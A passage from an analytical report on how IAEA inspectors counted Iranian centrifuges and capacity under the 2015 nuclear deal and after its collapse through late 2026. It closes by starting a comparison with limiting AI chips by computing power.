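Counting the machines was simpler, because there were only 30 cascades of known size and inspectors could count the installed machines directly. Paragraph 71 gave them access to the relevant buildings at Natanz for 15 years, daily if they asked. Between visits they relied on seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance. Some seals reported their status electronically, so inspectors could learn without a visit that a store had been opened. Online monitors measured the enrichment level. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA put the cost of all its work under the deal, including wider inspections elsewhere in Iran, at €9.2 million a year.

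The deal also had inspectors track rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, because a count at Natanz could not reveal centrifuges assembled elsewhere. Iran had to declare every tube and bellows, including those inside finished machines, and the IAEA could count and number them. Each IR-1 had four rotor tubes, so the machines Iran had installed before the deal contained more than 70,000 tubes. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made these parts so that inspectors could monitor its use. This equipment included flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, and filament-winding machines, which make tubes from fibre.

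Suppose one IR-1 at Natanz crashes. Inspectors confirm the failure, and Iran removes the machine and replaces it with an IR-1 from the stock that the IAEA monitors in Hall B. The plant has as many machines as before, and the store has one fewer. The annex does not specify where the broken machine must go, but Iran must report any change in the inventory of tubes and bellows. In its next quarterly report, the IAEA adds one to the number of IR-1s withdrawn from storage.

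The figures start with the IAEA's finding on 16 January 2016 that Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1s installed at the plant. The IAEA (2016) also confirmed that all the surplus machines were in Hall B. The later figures come from its quarterly reports, including *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued in May, and reports with the same title issued in September and November. The last row comes from its June 2017 report.

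| Report | IR-1s installed at the main Natanz plant | Spares withdrawn since the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | no more than 5,060 | no figure |
| May 2016 | 5,060 | 0 |
| September 2016 | 5,060 | 96 |
| November 2016 | no more than 5,060 | 48 |
| June 2017 | no more than 5,060 | 48 |

In November 2016 the wording in the reports changed from "5060" to "no more than 5060". The new wording allows for places left empty while a broken machine awaits replacement, but the later reports therefore don't show exactly how many centrifuges were installed. Iran always withdrew spares in multiples of 48, so it probably took them out in batches rather than one at a time as machines failed.

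The May, September and November reports cover about eight and a half months. In that time Iran withdrew 144 machines from storage, a rate of about 200 a year, or 4% of the plant's machines. At that rate, the roughly 12,000 stored IR-1s would have lasted more than 50 years before the stock fell to 500. Even if half of them did not work, Iran would have had no permitted reason to make new ones within the ten years. The IAEA reported throughout 2016 that Iran had made none.

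The IAEA left it to governments to decide whether Iran was complying. It reported its findings paragraph by paragraph, under a standard statement that it had "verified and monitored" Iran's commitments. *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) quotes this statement from the November 2017 report. The US administration had to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days to keep sanctions suspended, and the Trump administration did so in April 2017. Iran was still complying in January 2019.

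Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, were more critical. They found that Iran was largely keeping to the nuclear limits but was pushing against them and sometimes exceeding them. Iran had twice gone over 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and it disputed that limit, they noted. The heavy water limit was more open to dispute than the centrifuge limit partly because of its wording. Under the annex, Iran could have "no more than" 5,060 centrifuges, but its heavy water needs "are estimated to be" 130 tonnes, which left room to argue about whether that number was a limit at all.

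### Stored machines, new rotor tubes and a better IR-1

The stored machines were the most obvious weakness. If all of them worked, the roughly 12,000 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms in storage had about three times the capacity of the plant the deal allowed. Inspectors could confirm every quarter that the machines were still there, but this did not lengthen the time Iran would need to reinstall them. The Institute for Science and International Security based its seven-month breakout estimate on that reinstallation time. The monitoring also depended on Iran's cooperation, which Iran began to withdraw in 2021.

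A dispute over centrifuge parts began within months. The IAEA verified on 7 March 2016 that Iran had stopped making rotor tubes. On 2 May Iran wrote that it intended to start again, and inspectors confirmed that it had done so on 26 June. In September the IAEA said technical discussions with Iran on the matter were "ongoing".

The quarterly reports do not give the number of tubes, the model they were for or the subject of the discussions. Iran had little need of tubes for the IR-1, given its stock of complete machines, so it may have been making them for the advanced models it was allowed to test. The IAEA reported that Iran had used the equipment only for activities the deal permitted. Outsiders could not check this, because what the deal permitted depended partly on Iran's confidential long-term enrichment plan. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had seen the plan,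 argued that it should not be secret.

The parties had also left open what would happen if the IR-1 improved. *Uranium*, the guide chapter written before the deal took effect, predicted that under the measuring procedure in paragraph 55, any significant improvement in the IR-1 would count as a breach of the cap. But the commission gave the IR-1 a fixed rating, so a better IR-1 would still have counted as one machine at 1.0 SWU.

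The template offered some protection, since Iran could not change the rotor's size or material without approval. It did not cover the rotor's speed, the temperature, the feed rate or the internal parts that guide the gas. The IR-1's average output had risen sharply once before without a change of model, and a further rise to 1.3 SWU a year would have cut the idealised breakout time to about eight months. The other parties could have argued that a machine with this output no longer matched the template. Iran could have replied that the template's figure was only an estimate, and neither document specifies how far actual output may exceed it.

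Inspectors would probably have noticed an improvement of that size, because they monitored the enrichment level and had to verify the stock of enriched uranium. Outside analysts could no longer calculate the IR-1's rating from the plant's record, because the quarterly reports of 2016 state only that Iran continued to enrich uranium, stayed at or below 3.67% and kept its stock to 300 kg or less.

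## The conversion rate between centrifuge models planned for after year ten

The limit of 5,060 IR-1s was to last ten years. Iran and the six powers agreed that for the next three years, the number of machines would depend on how much each one could enrich. This rule was part of the long-term enrichment plan that Iran had given to the IAEA in confidence. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016. *Confidential text eases Iran nuke constraints* (Jahn, 2016) reported that from year 11 Iran could replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 newer machines, each up to five times as efficient. Two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security published the plan's provisions, which an official who had seen the document confirmed.

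Commentators disagreed about whether the plan counted as part of the deal. Iran Times (2016) described it as a unilateral Iranian document, and Chin and Lincy considered it "neither restrictive nor binding". In the deal's main text, available in the United States Institute of Peace's *The Final Deal* (2015), the parties called Iran's commitments under the plan "voluntary" but also wrote that Iran "will abide by" them. Under the technical annex that the EEAS published, the IAEA checks every year that Iran is keeping to the plan.

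The procedure for measuring centrifuges, which the European External Action Service published, is better evidence that the other parties accepted the rule. Under it, the measured output of each model determines Iran's installed capacity in years 11 to 13. According to the IAEA (2020), all participants in the Joint Commission developed and endorsed the procedure. Every party had therefore agreed to base the later limit on capacity, whatever the plan's legal force.

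### The formula

At the start of year 11, Iran would begin taking IR-2ms, IR-4s or both out of storage and phasing out its IR-1s. The plan put the starting capacity at that of 5,060 IR-1s, with "roughly" 1 SWU a year each. Capacity would then grow at a fairly steady rate until the end of year 13. The final number of new machines depended on their rating:

- At 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500 machines.
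- At 5 SWU a year or more, it could have 2,500.
- Between those ratings, the number was inversely proportional to the rating.

Inverse proportion means that the number of machines multiplied by the rating stays the same. The two ends of the range don't quite match, since 3,500 × 3.6 is 12,600 and 2,500 × 5 is 12,500. The Institute treats the difference as negligible and uses 12,500 SWU a year throughout. Between 3.6 and 5, therefore,

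number of machines = 12,500 / rating

An IR-4 achieved about 3.8 SWU a year in a full cascade. At that rating, a total capacity of 12,500 SWU a year would have allowed Iran 3,289 machines. The table gives the number of machines for this and four other ratings.

| Rating (SWU a year) | Machines allowed | Total capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 3.8 | 3,289 | 12,500 |
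| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

The formula works as a capacity cap only when each centrifuge produces between 3.6 and 5 SWU a year. Outside that range, it limits only the number of machines. If the new centrifuges produced less than 3.6 SWU, Iran could not install more than 3,500 to make up the loss. If they produced more than 5 SWU, Iran could still install 2,500, so its capacity could exceed 12,500 SWU a year. At 6 SWU per machine, capacity would be 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth above that level.

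Iran could also run a mixture of models. The plan provided for the numbers of IR-2ms and IR-4s to be set "proportionally", and for fewer of them if Iran kept some IR-1s running. The natural reading is that each machine uses up its own rating from the total of 12,500. Suppose Iran installs the 1,008 IR-2ms from its main plant, at 3.7 SWU each, and keeps 1,000 IR-1s, which the measuring procedure rates at 1.0. That leaves

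12,500 − 3,730 − 1,000 = 7,770 SWU a year

At 3.8 SWU each, Iran could add about 2,045 IR-4s, for a total of 4,053 machines.

The conversion rate in this example is 3.8 IR-1s to one IR-4. It slightly favours the newer machine, because an IR-1 actually delivered closer to 0.9 SWU than 1.0. Keeping 1,000 IR-1s would use 1,000 SWU of Iran's allowance but provide only about 900.

The plan limited Iran's two most powerful models under test, the IR-6 and IR-8, by number rather than by the conversion formula. From the middle of year 12, Iran could test one full cascade of each, with up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s, without giving up any IR-2ms or IR-4s in exchange.

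### Adjusting the number every eight months

Nobody could know in 2015 how well an IR-4 would work in a production hall more than ten years later. The plan therefore tied the number of machines to repeated measurements. The first result would determine how many more cascades Iran could add, and the number of machines would then go up or down every eight months with each new result.

Suppose that late in year 13 Iran has 3,289 IR-4s with a rating of 3.8. If the next measurement is 4.2, the allowance falls to 2,976 and Iran has to remove 313 machines, or nearly two cascades. If it is 3.4, Iran can add only 211 machines before it reaches the limit of 3,500, and even with those its total capacity falls to 11,900 SWU a year.

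The Institute pointed out that the formula gave Iran a reason to raise the output of its machines above 5 SWU. Up to 5 SWU, a better machine only meant that Iran could have fewer of them, but above that, every extra SWU per machine added 2,500 SWU a year to the plant. The Institute expected Iran to try faster rotors, which it thought difficult but achievable. An IR-4 would have to spin 12% faster to go from 3.8 to 6 SWU under Dirac's formula, in which output grows with the fourth power of speed, or 26% faster if output grew only with the square.

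The Institute found nothing in the plan or the deal's public text to stop Iran from developing faster rotors, even in the first ten years. To do so, Iran would probably have had to import better materials and equipment, some of which required approval under the deal. The IR-4 was also hard to improve because its bellows were made of carbon fibre, which is less flexible than the steel in the IR-2m and cracks more easily.

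The formula suggests that Iran had a reason to seek a low rating during the tests, though the Institute does not mention this. The possible gain depends on the machines' actual capacity. If machines capable of 3.8 SWU a year were rated at 3.6, Iran could install 3,500 of them and have 13,300 SWU a year, 6% more than intended. A rating below 3.6 would add nothing, because Iran could install no more than 3,500 machines. But if the machines were capable of 5 SWU a year, a rating of 3.6 would give Iran 17,500 SWU a year, about 40% more than intended.

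Iran would have had some private information before the first official measurement. The procedure provided for an earlier test of a small IR-4 cascade in the six months before year ten, and Iran did not have to share the results with the IAEA or the commission.

If the IAEA and Iran could not resolve a difference between their figures in a later test, the IAEA would refer the matter to the Joint Commission. Bauer and Clawson (2017) note in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that the commission took decisions by consensus, so Iran could have blocked a rating it disliked. Anyone could compare the number of IR-1s in an IAEA report with the limit of 5,060, but to judge whether 3,289 IR-4s were too many, an outsider would have needed a rating that only the IAEA and the parties were due to receive.

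### Fewer machines and three times the capacity

To estimate Iran's capacity at the end of year 13, the Institute added one cascade of IR-6s and one of IR-8s to the 12,500 SWU a year from the IR-2ms and IR-4s. It assumed 6.5 SWU for each IR-6 and 13 for each IR-8:

12,500 + (150 × 6.5) + (84 × 13) = 14,567 SWU a year

The 5,060 IR-1s that these machines would replace could produce between 4,500 and 5,060 SWU a year, so capacity would roughly triple. Over the same three years, the number of centrifuges would fall from 5,060 to between 2,734 and 3,734, a cut of 26 to 46%.

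The Institute then divided the official 12-month breakout time by three and got four months. A year earlier, after talking to American and European officials, it had expected six months. Jahn's article also gave six months, or less if the new machines were more than twice as productive in total.

Dividing in this way is reasonable as long as the stock of enriched uranium stays at 300 kg, because the remaining work is then the same. In the idealised calculation, 4,420 SWU of work at 14,567 SWU a year takes 3.6 months. The Institute acknowledged that simple scaling might underestimate breakout time. Preparation time, for example, does not shrink when the centrifuges improve. If one of the original 12 months were spent preparing the plant, only the other 11 would shrink, and breakout would take about 4.7 months.

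On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any machines in storage. Iran had agreed to make only as many centrifuges as were "consistent" with the plan, but neither the plan nor the deal defined "consistent". The Institute feared that Iran would interpret the word as allowing hundreds or even thousands of extra IR-2ms and IR-4s, because Iran wanted to expand rapidly to 100,000 SWU a year after year 13.

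The annex itself allowed for a reserve of the best models. After year ten, Iran could make up to 200 complete IR-6s and 200 complete IR-8s a year, to be stored under IAEA monitoring until it needed them. At the full rate, it would have had 600 of each by the end of year 13, but the plan provided for only 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s. The remaining machines would have had a capacity of about 9,600 SWU a year at the Institute's ratings, nearly twice that of the 5,060 IR-1s. The other parties could have objected that Iran was allowed to make these machines only to meet its needs, which were much lower under the plan.

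### How the deal's defenders replied

American officials did not dispute that breakout time would fall after year ten. Moniz, the energy secretary, told the Associated Press that the government had promised a one-year breakout time only for the first ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's nuclear deal starts to end after 10 years, not 15 years* (2016). Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, said that breakout time would not "go off a cliff" and would not be cut in half by year 11.

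The idealised calculation supports Toner on the timing. If capacity rose evenly from 5,060 to 12,500 SWU a year, breakout time would fall from 10.5 months at the start of year 11 to 7.0 months at the end of that year. It would fall to 5.3 months, about half the starting value, by the end of year 12, and to 4.2 months by the end of year 13, not counting the IR-6s and IR-8s.

An unnamed American official told Jahn that breakout time would come down gradually, largely because Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas until year 15. Iran also had to keep enrichment at or below 3.67% until then. These limits would have made a large difference. With several tonnes of enriched gas, as it had before the deal, Iran would have needed only about 1,460 SWU for a bomb, which a plant with 14,567 SWU a year could have supplied in a little over a month.

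But the limit on the stock was already part of the 12-month estimate, so it could not offset a tripling of capacity. The decline would have been gradual mainly because Iran had to install the machines over three years. After year 15, a plant of this size could have increased the stock from the permitted 300 kg of gas to the 1.24 tonnes needed for one bomb in about two and a half months, without enriching above 3.67%.

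At a briefing on 19 July, Toner also described the planned expansion as "measured, incremental growth" suited to a civilian programme. He said that the six powers and the IAEA had thoroughly reviewed what was most likely the same plan, and that inspectors would detect any attempt to make a weapon, according to Iran Watch's *State Department Spokesperson Mark Toner Addresses AP Story on Iran's Long-Term Enrichment* (2016). The growth was small beside Iran's stated ambitions. Fuelling the Bushehr reactor would take about seven times the year-13 total, and Chin and Lincy report that in October 2015 Khamenei asked the government to plan for 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. The Institute, however, thought a programme of this size was unlikely to pay its way but could still shorten breakout considerably.

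### When year 11 began

The start of the new rule appears to fall in January 2026, a year earlier than the 2027 date given by the Institute and Jahn and repeated by Davenport (2016) in *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*. The periods in the annex run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so year 11 began in January 2026. The Institute wrote in August 2016 that the deal was in its first year, which also puts the start of year 11 in 2026. Jahn described January 2027 as 11 years after implementation, which is when year 11 ends.

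The later date would also have left a one-year gap between the end of the limit on IR-1s and the start of the rule meant to follow it. Under the deal's main text, Iran was to begin phasing out its IR-1s "in 10 years". The formula would therefore have applied from January 2026 to January 2029, and the limits on the enriched uranium stock and the enrichment level would have lasted until January 2031.

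Iran never reached the first measurement under the deal. In September 2019, after the United States withdrew, it stopped observing the limits on advanced centrifuges and began accumulating enriched uranium from them, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimates that three years later Iran's operating capacity was about 16,600 SWU a year, already more than the 14,567 that the Institute had expected under the plan by the end of year 13.

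## What happened to the counts when Iran installed newer models

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then abandoned them in stages, which Iran Watch lists by date. In mid-2019 it exceeded the limits on enrichment level and stockpile size. That autumn it expanded its work on advanced centrifuges and resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer limit the number of centrifuges in operation.

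The first advanced machines began enriching at the main Natanz plant ten months later, in a cascade of 174 IR-2ms. This clearly broke the 2015 rule, which allowed only IR-1s there. Whether it would also have broken a capacity cap of 5,060 SWU a year depends on the IR-1's rating. If all 5,060 IR-1s were still running, the new cascade brought the plant to about 5,200 SWU a year at 0.9 SWU per IR-1, but only 4,690 at 0.8. If the deal had limited the total number of centrifuges regardless of model, Iran could have stayed within the limit by switching off two IR-1 cascades.

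### When each model entered production

IAEA reports distinguish between installed centrifuges, centrifuges receiving gas and centrifuges accumulating enriched uranium. An operator testing a machine can mix the product and waste back together, so no enriched uranium accumulates. Iran Watch counts a machine as in production only if it is accumulating enriched uranium.

The IR-2m was the first advanced model to enter production at the main plant, in November 2020. Iran Watch dates the first use of the IR-4 at Natanz to late 2020 as well. In April 2021 Iran began using IR-4s and IR-6s at the pilot plant to enrich uranium to 60%.

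The IR-6 reached the main plant in the summer of 2022. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) report in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that on 31 August inspectors found Iran feeding 36 cascades of IR-1s, six of IR-2ms, two of IR-4s and two of IR-6s there to make uranium enriched up to 5%. A third IR-6 cascade was running by 6 September.

An operating count can depend heavily on the day of the visit. Iran had 166 IR-6s installed at Fordow by November 2021 and began feeding them that month. The number installed then stayed the same, but the machines were not enriching on 24 May 2022 and were enriching again by the end of August.

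### Machines and capacity from 2016 to 2025

The table below lists the machines operating at the main Natanz plant and Fordow on four dates. It leaves out the pilot plant and uses the same rating for each model on every date, so any change in capacity comes from a change in the number or mix of machines. The ratings for the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 are those achieved in full cascades. The rating for the IR-6 is 3.6 SWU a year, which is Albright and colleagues' estimate after they lowered it in 2022.

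| Date | Model | Operating machines | Rating (SWU a year) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Share of machines | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | IR-1 | 5,060 | 0.9 | 4,554 | 100% | 100% |
| January 2021 | IR-1 | 6,104 | 0.9 | 5,494 | 95% | 81% |
| January 2021 | IR-2m | 348 | 3.7 | 1,288 | 5% | 19% |
| January 2021 | **Total** | **6,452** | | **6,781** | | |
| September 2022 | IR-1 | 7,094 | 0.9 | 6,385 | 76% | 44% |
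| September 2022 | IR-2m | 1,044 | 3.7 | 3,863 | 11% | 26% |
| September 2022 | IR-4 | 348 | 3.8 | 1,322 | 4% | 9% |
| September 2022 | IR-6 | 854 | 3.6 | 3,074 | 9% | 21% |
| September 2022 | **Total** | **9,340** | | **14,644** | | |
| May 2025 | IR-1 | 7,248 | 0.9 | 6,523 | 44% | 16% |
| May 2025 | IR-2m | 5,394 | 3.7 | 19,958 | 33% | 49% |
| May 2025 | IR-4 | 2,088 | 3.8 | 7,934 | 13% | 20% |
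| May 2025 | IR-6 | 1,742 | 3.6 | 6,271 | 11% | 15% |
| May 2025 | **Total** | **16,472** | | **40,687** | | |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. The January 2021 figures are a reconstruction. They combine the 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz, assumed to be still running, with the 1,044 IR-1s that began enriching to 20% at Fordow that month and two IR-2m cascades at Natanz. For September 2022, the number of IR-1s at Natanz is the published total minus the advanced machines, counted at 174 per cascade.

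From January 2016 to May 2025, the number of operating machines a little more than tripled, while capacity grew almost ninefold. Counting only IR-1s would show a 43% increase and leave out five-sixths of the capacity in May 2025. Advanced machines overtook IR-1s in capacity before they did in number. By September 2022, they supplied 56% of the capacity with 24% of the machines. According to Iran Watch, advanced machines in production first outnumbered IR-1s in early 2025.

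Including the pilot plant, Albright and colleagues counted 9,876 operating machines in September 2022, with a capacity of 16,586 SWU a year, equal to that of about 18,400 IR-1s. Their previous quarterly report gave a total of 12,572 SWU, so capacity had risen by a third in about three months. Part of the rise came from new IR-6 cascades, and the rest came from cascades that Iran had already installed but not been using, which a count of installed machines would not have shown as growth.

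### Installed and operating machines

Comparing May 2025 with the period just before the deal shows most clearly how a machine total can mislead. The next table covers the same two sites and uses the same ratings.

| | Before the deal | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed machines | 19,138 | 20,212 | +6% |
| Capacity of installed machines (SWU a year) | 20,000 | 54,700 | +173% |
| Operating machines | 9,852 | 16,472 | +67% |
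| Capacity of operating machines (SWU a year) | 8,900 | 40,700 | +359% |

Iran had almost as many centrifuges installed in 2025 as in 2015, but they could do nearly three times as much separative work because Iran had replaced thousands of IR-1s with newer models.

In May 2025, 3,740 installed centrifuges, all advanced models, were not in production. Starting them would have added about 14,000 SWU a year, three times the capacity of the plant that the deal allowed. The gap between installed and producing machines had been wider for some models earlier. In November 2022, Iran Watch reported nearly 2,700 installed IR-2ms, but only 1,044 were producing enriched uranium at the main plant.

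The numbers for 2025 are partly estimates. The IAEA reported how many cascades Iran was running, and Iran Watch multiplied those counts by the cascade sizes in Iran's design information, such as 174 centrifuges for the IR-2m. If the IR-2m cascades held 164 each, the number of centrifuges operating would fall by 310 and total capacity by about 3%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the capacity ratings.

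### The effect of low and high ratings

The table applies four sets of ratings to the 16,472 machines operating in May 2025. The first is the set used above, and the other three come from Iran Watch.

| Ratings | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | IR-6 | Total (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used above | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 40,700 |
| Iran Watch, low end | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 46,200 |
| Iran Watch, assumed in operation | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 6.6 | 47,200 |
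| Iran Watch, high end | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60,600 |

The highest total is about 50% above the lowest. That spread is only slightly wider than the 43% for a plant of IR-1s alone, which are rated between 0.7 and 1.0 SWU. But the plant was much larger by 2025, so the uncertainty came to about 20,000 SWU a year, more than four times the total capacity the deal allowed.

More than half of that difference comes from the IR-6, which made up only 11% of the machines. The high figure of 10 SWU is Iran's claim and may count kilograms of gas. The disagreement between 3.6 and 6.6 is harder to settle because both figures draw on the machine's performance in about the same period. Iran Watch reasons that two IR-6 cascades at Fordow made the 5% enriched feed for the plant's IR-1s in 2022, and that each IR-6 would have had to do at least 6.6 SWU a year to make enough. This assumes the IR-6s supplied all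 the feed, but Iran could also have used its stock of 5% uranium from Natanz.

Changing a model's rating between reports can also hide or inflate the reported growth in capacity. If Albright and colleagues had used their institute's 2016 estimate of 6.5 SWU a year for the IR-6, the roughly 1,000 IR-6s running in full cascades would have added 2,950 SWU a year to their September 2022 total. By comparison, the total they reported had risen by about 4,000 SWU a year since the previous report.

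The number of centrifuges matters less for breakout once Iran has a large stock of 60% enriched uranium, because enriching to 60% is more than 90% of the work needed to reach weapon grade. According to Iran Watch, producing enough material for one bomb takes 96 SWU from such a stock, compared with about 4,000 SWU from natural uranium.

### Losing track of production

Inspectors could see the cascades at Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, but they had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making by then. In February 2021 Iran stopped declaring its rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors to the IAEA. It also withheld the recordings from the agency's monitoring equipment, though the cameras kept running under a temporary agreement. Inspectors could have used the recordings to fill the gap if diplomacy had revived the deal.

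The arrangement had already failed at an important workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, where Albright and colleagues describe a gap in the IAEA's knowledge of advanced centrifuge manufacturing from June 2021 to January 2022. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran had the agency remove 27 cameras and other monitoring devices. In September, the IAEA warned that "considerable challenges" would remain even if Iran supplied all its records and the recovered data were complete. Some cameras returned to centrifuge workshops in May 2023, but inspectors could not see the recordings.

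IAEA (2025), a report from that September, concluded that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of seals, cameras and declarations that lets an inspector say where a machine has been since the last visit. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already said in June 2024, in a statement quoted by Iran Watch, that the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

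The loss also meant that by September 2022 inspectors could no longer tell how many surplus IR-1s and IR-2ms Iran had taken out of storage, so the new cascades might have held old machines or new ones. But Albright had counted about 1,200 IR-2ms in 2015, and Iran Watch listed 7,060 installed in May 2025, so Iran must have made nearly 5,900 more. Including IR-4s and IR-6s, Iran has made more than 13,000 advanced machines since the deal, most of them probably after inspectors lost access to the workshops.

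Those are only the machines Iran installed where inspectors could see them. It could have made others and stored them elsewhere. If it kept back one machine for every ten it installed, the hidden reserve would be about 1,300 centrifuges. At 3.7 SWU each, they would have slightly more capacity than the whole plant the deal allowed. There is no public evidence of a reserve of that size, but the IAEA lacks the records to rule it out.

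### Strikes, war and the end of access

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran had 21,951 installed in May, including those at the pilot plant, so the institute seems to have counted every installed machine as lost. No inspector has been able to check this.

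In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides met in Cairo in September and agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. In the meantime inspectors had visited some undamaged sites. They had not returned to the bombed sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

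The deal's remaining legal force ran out in the same period. The Security Council resolution that endorsed it, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, in October 2025. European governments restored the earlier UN sanctions before then. The IAEA now reports on Iran under those earlier resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment. If those resolutions apply, the permitted number of operating centrifuges fell from 5,060 to zero shortly before the ten-year cap would have expired in January 2026.

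The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped verification once more. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. The heaviest fighting subsided in April. In early June inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor, the only declared site they had reached in that reporting period.

In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA said it "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges". It also could not tell whether Iran had stopped making, assembling or testing them.

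### What inspectors still did not know in November 2026

The IAEA's reports of 1 September 2026 recorded no progress, according to tportal's *Nestao iranski uranij dovoljan za deset nuklearnih bombi*, a Croatian account of Reuters reporting. Inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025, and it was unclear how much enriched uranium had survived. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, for the first time in 20 years.

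A further report, dated 13 November, still gives the stock as of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* lists 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, and the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of either. Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in three months. For lack of evidence, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but it did not find that Iran had done so.

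The November report also highlighted an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that the attacks targeted, but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. Iran has not let inspectors see the design plans either, so the number and model of centrifuges it was meant to hold are not publicly known.

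Enriching a bomb's worth of 60% uranium to weapons grade takes 96 SWU. Even a small plant with one cascade of 174 IR-6s could do that in one to two months, depending on which rating of the IR-6 is right.

Iran could also produce new centrifuges. A tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, was meant to hold a workshop assembling several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found no visible sign that the June 2025 strikes had hit it. Five months after the strikes, the complex was not yet operating, but the tunnels appeared to be nearly finished.

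### Proposals for a new limit

Negotiators have discussed enrichment on and off in 2026, but the reported terms concern the enrichment level and the uranium stock, not the number or capacity of centrifuges. In June, Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) listed the four issues as limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. A memorandum read to journalists a week later required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

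On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) described a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the same level as in 2015. Iran would dilute its 60% uranium, and inspectors would return on terms not yet specified. The account relies on unnamed sources of the Saudi channel Al Arabiya. Six days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that suspending or reducing enrichment was not yet under discussion: "we are not at that stage at all right now" (Report.az, *Baghaei*, 2026).

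By 21 November the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, again citing Al Arabiya, reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and not resume enrichment. Araghchi, now Iran's foreign minister, thought a "fair formula" on enrichment was possible within a wider agreement but ruled out sending the 60% uranium abroad.

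An enrichment limit of 3.67% would not by itself restrict the size of a rebuilt plant. With the capacity operating in May 2025, Iran could make one significant quantity in about seven weeks, starting from natural uranium. To limit machines or capacity, the parties would first need a list of the centrifuges Iran still has, and inspectors would have to check it against production records that have a gap that began in February 2021.

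## Counting AI chips by generation or by total computing power

Governments that want to limit AI development by limiting hardware face a choice much like the one over Natanz. Companies train and run the largest AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, many designed by the American firm Nvidia, and each new generation is more powerful than the last. Governments could set a limit for one specific generation, count chips of every generation alike, or cap total computing power.

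American export rules and draft treaties have mostly counted AI chips by total computing power. One of those drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), borrows from several nuclear treaties but explains its choice of unit without mentioning centrifuges. The comparisons with Iran below are therefore extrapolations from the numbers, not the drafters' own arguments.

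### From operations per second to H100-equivalents

Engineers usually measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion of these operations per second. FLOP/s is a rate, like SWU per year, while FLOP without the "/s" is an amount, like SWU, and can measure the total computing used to train one AI system.

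Any figure for a chip's speed also needs to come with a precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second with half the bits. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 TFLOP/s at 8 bits.

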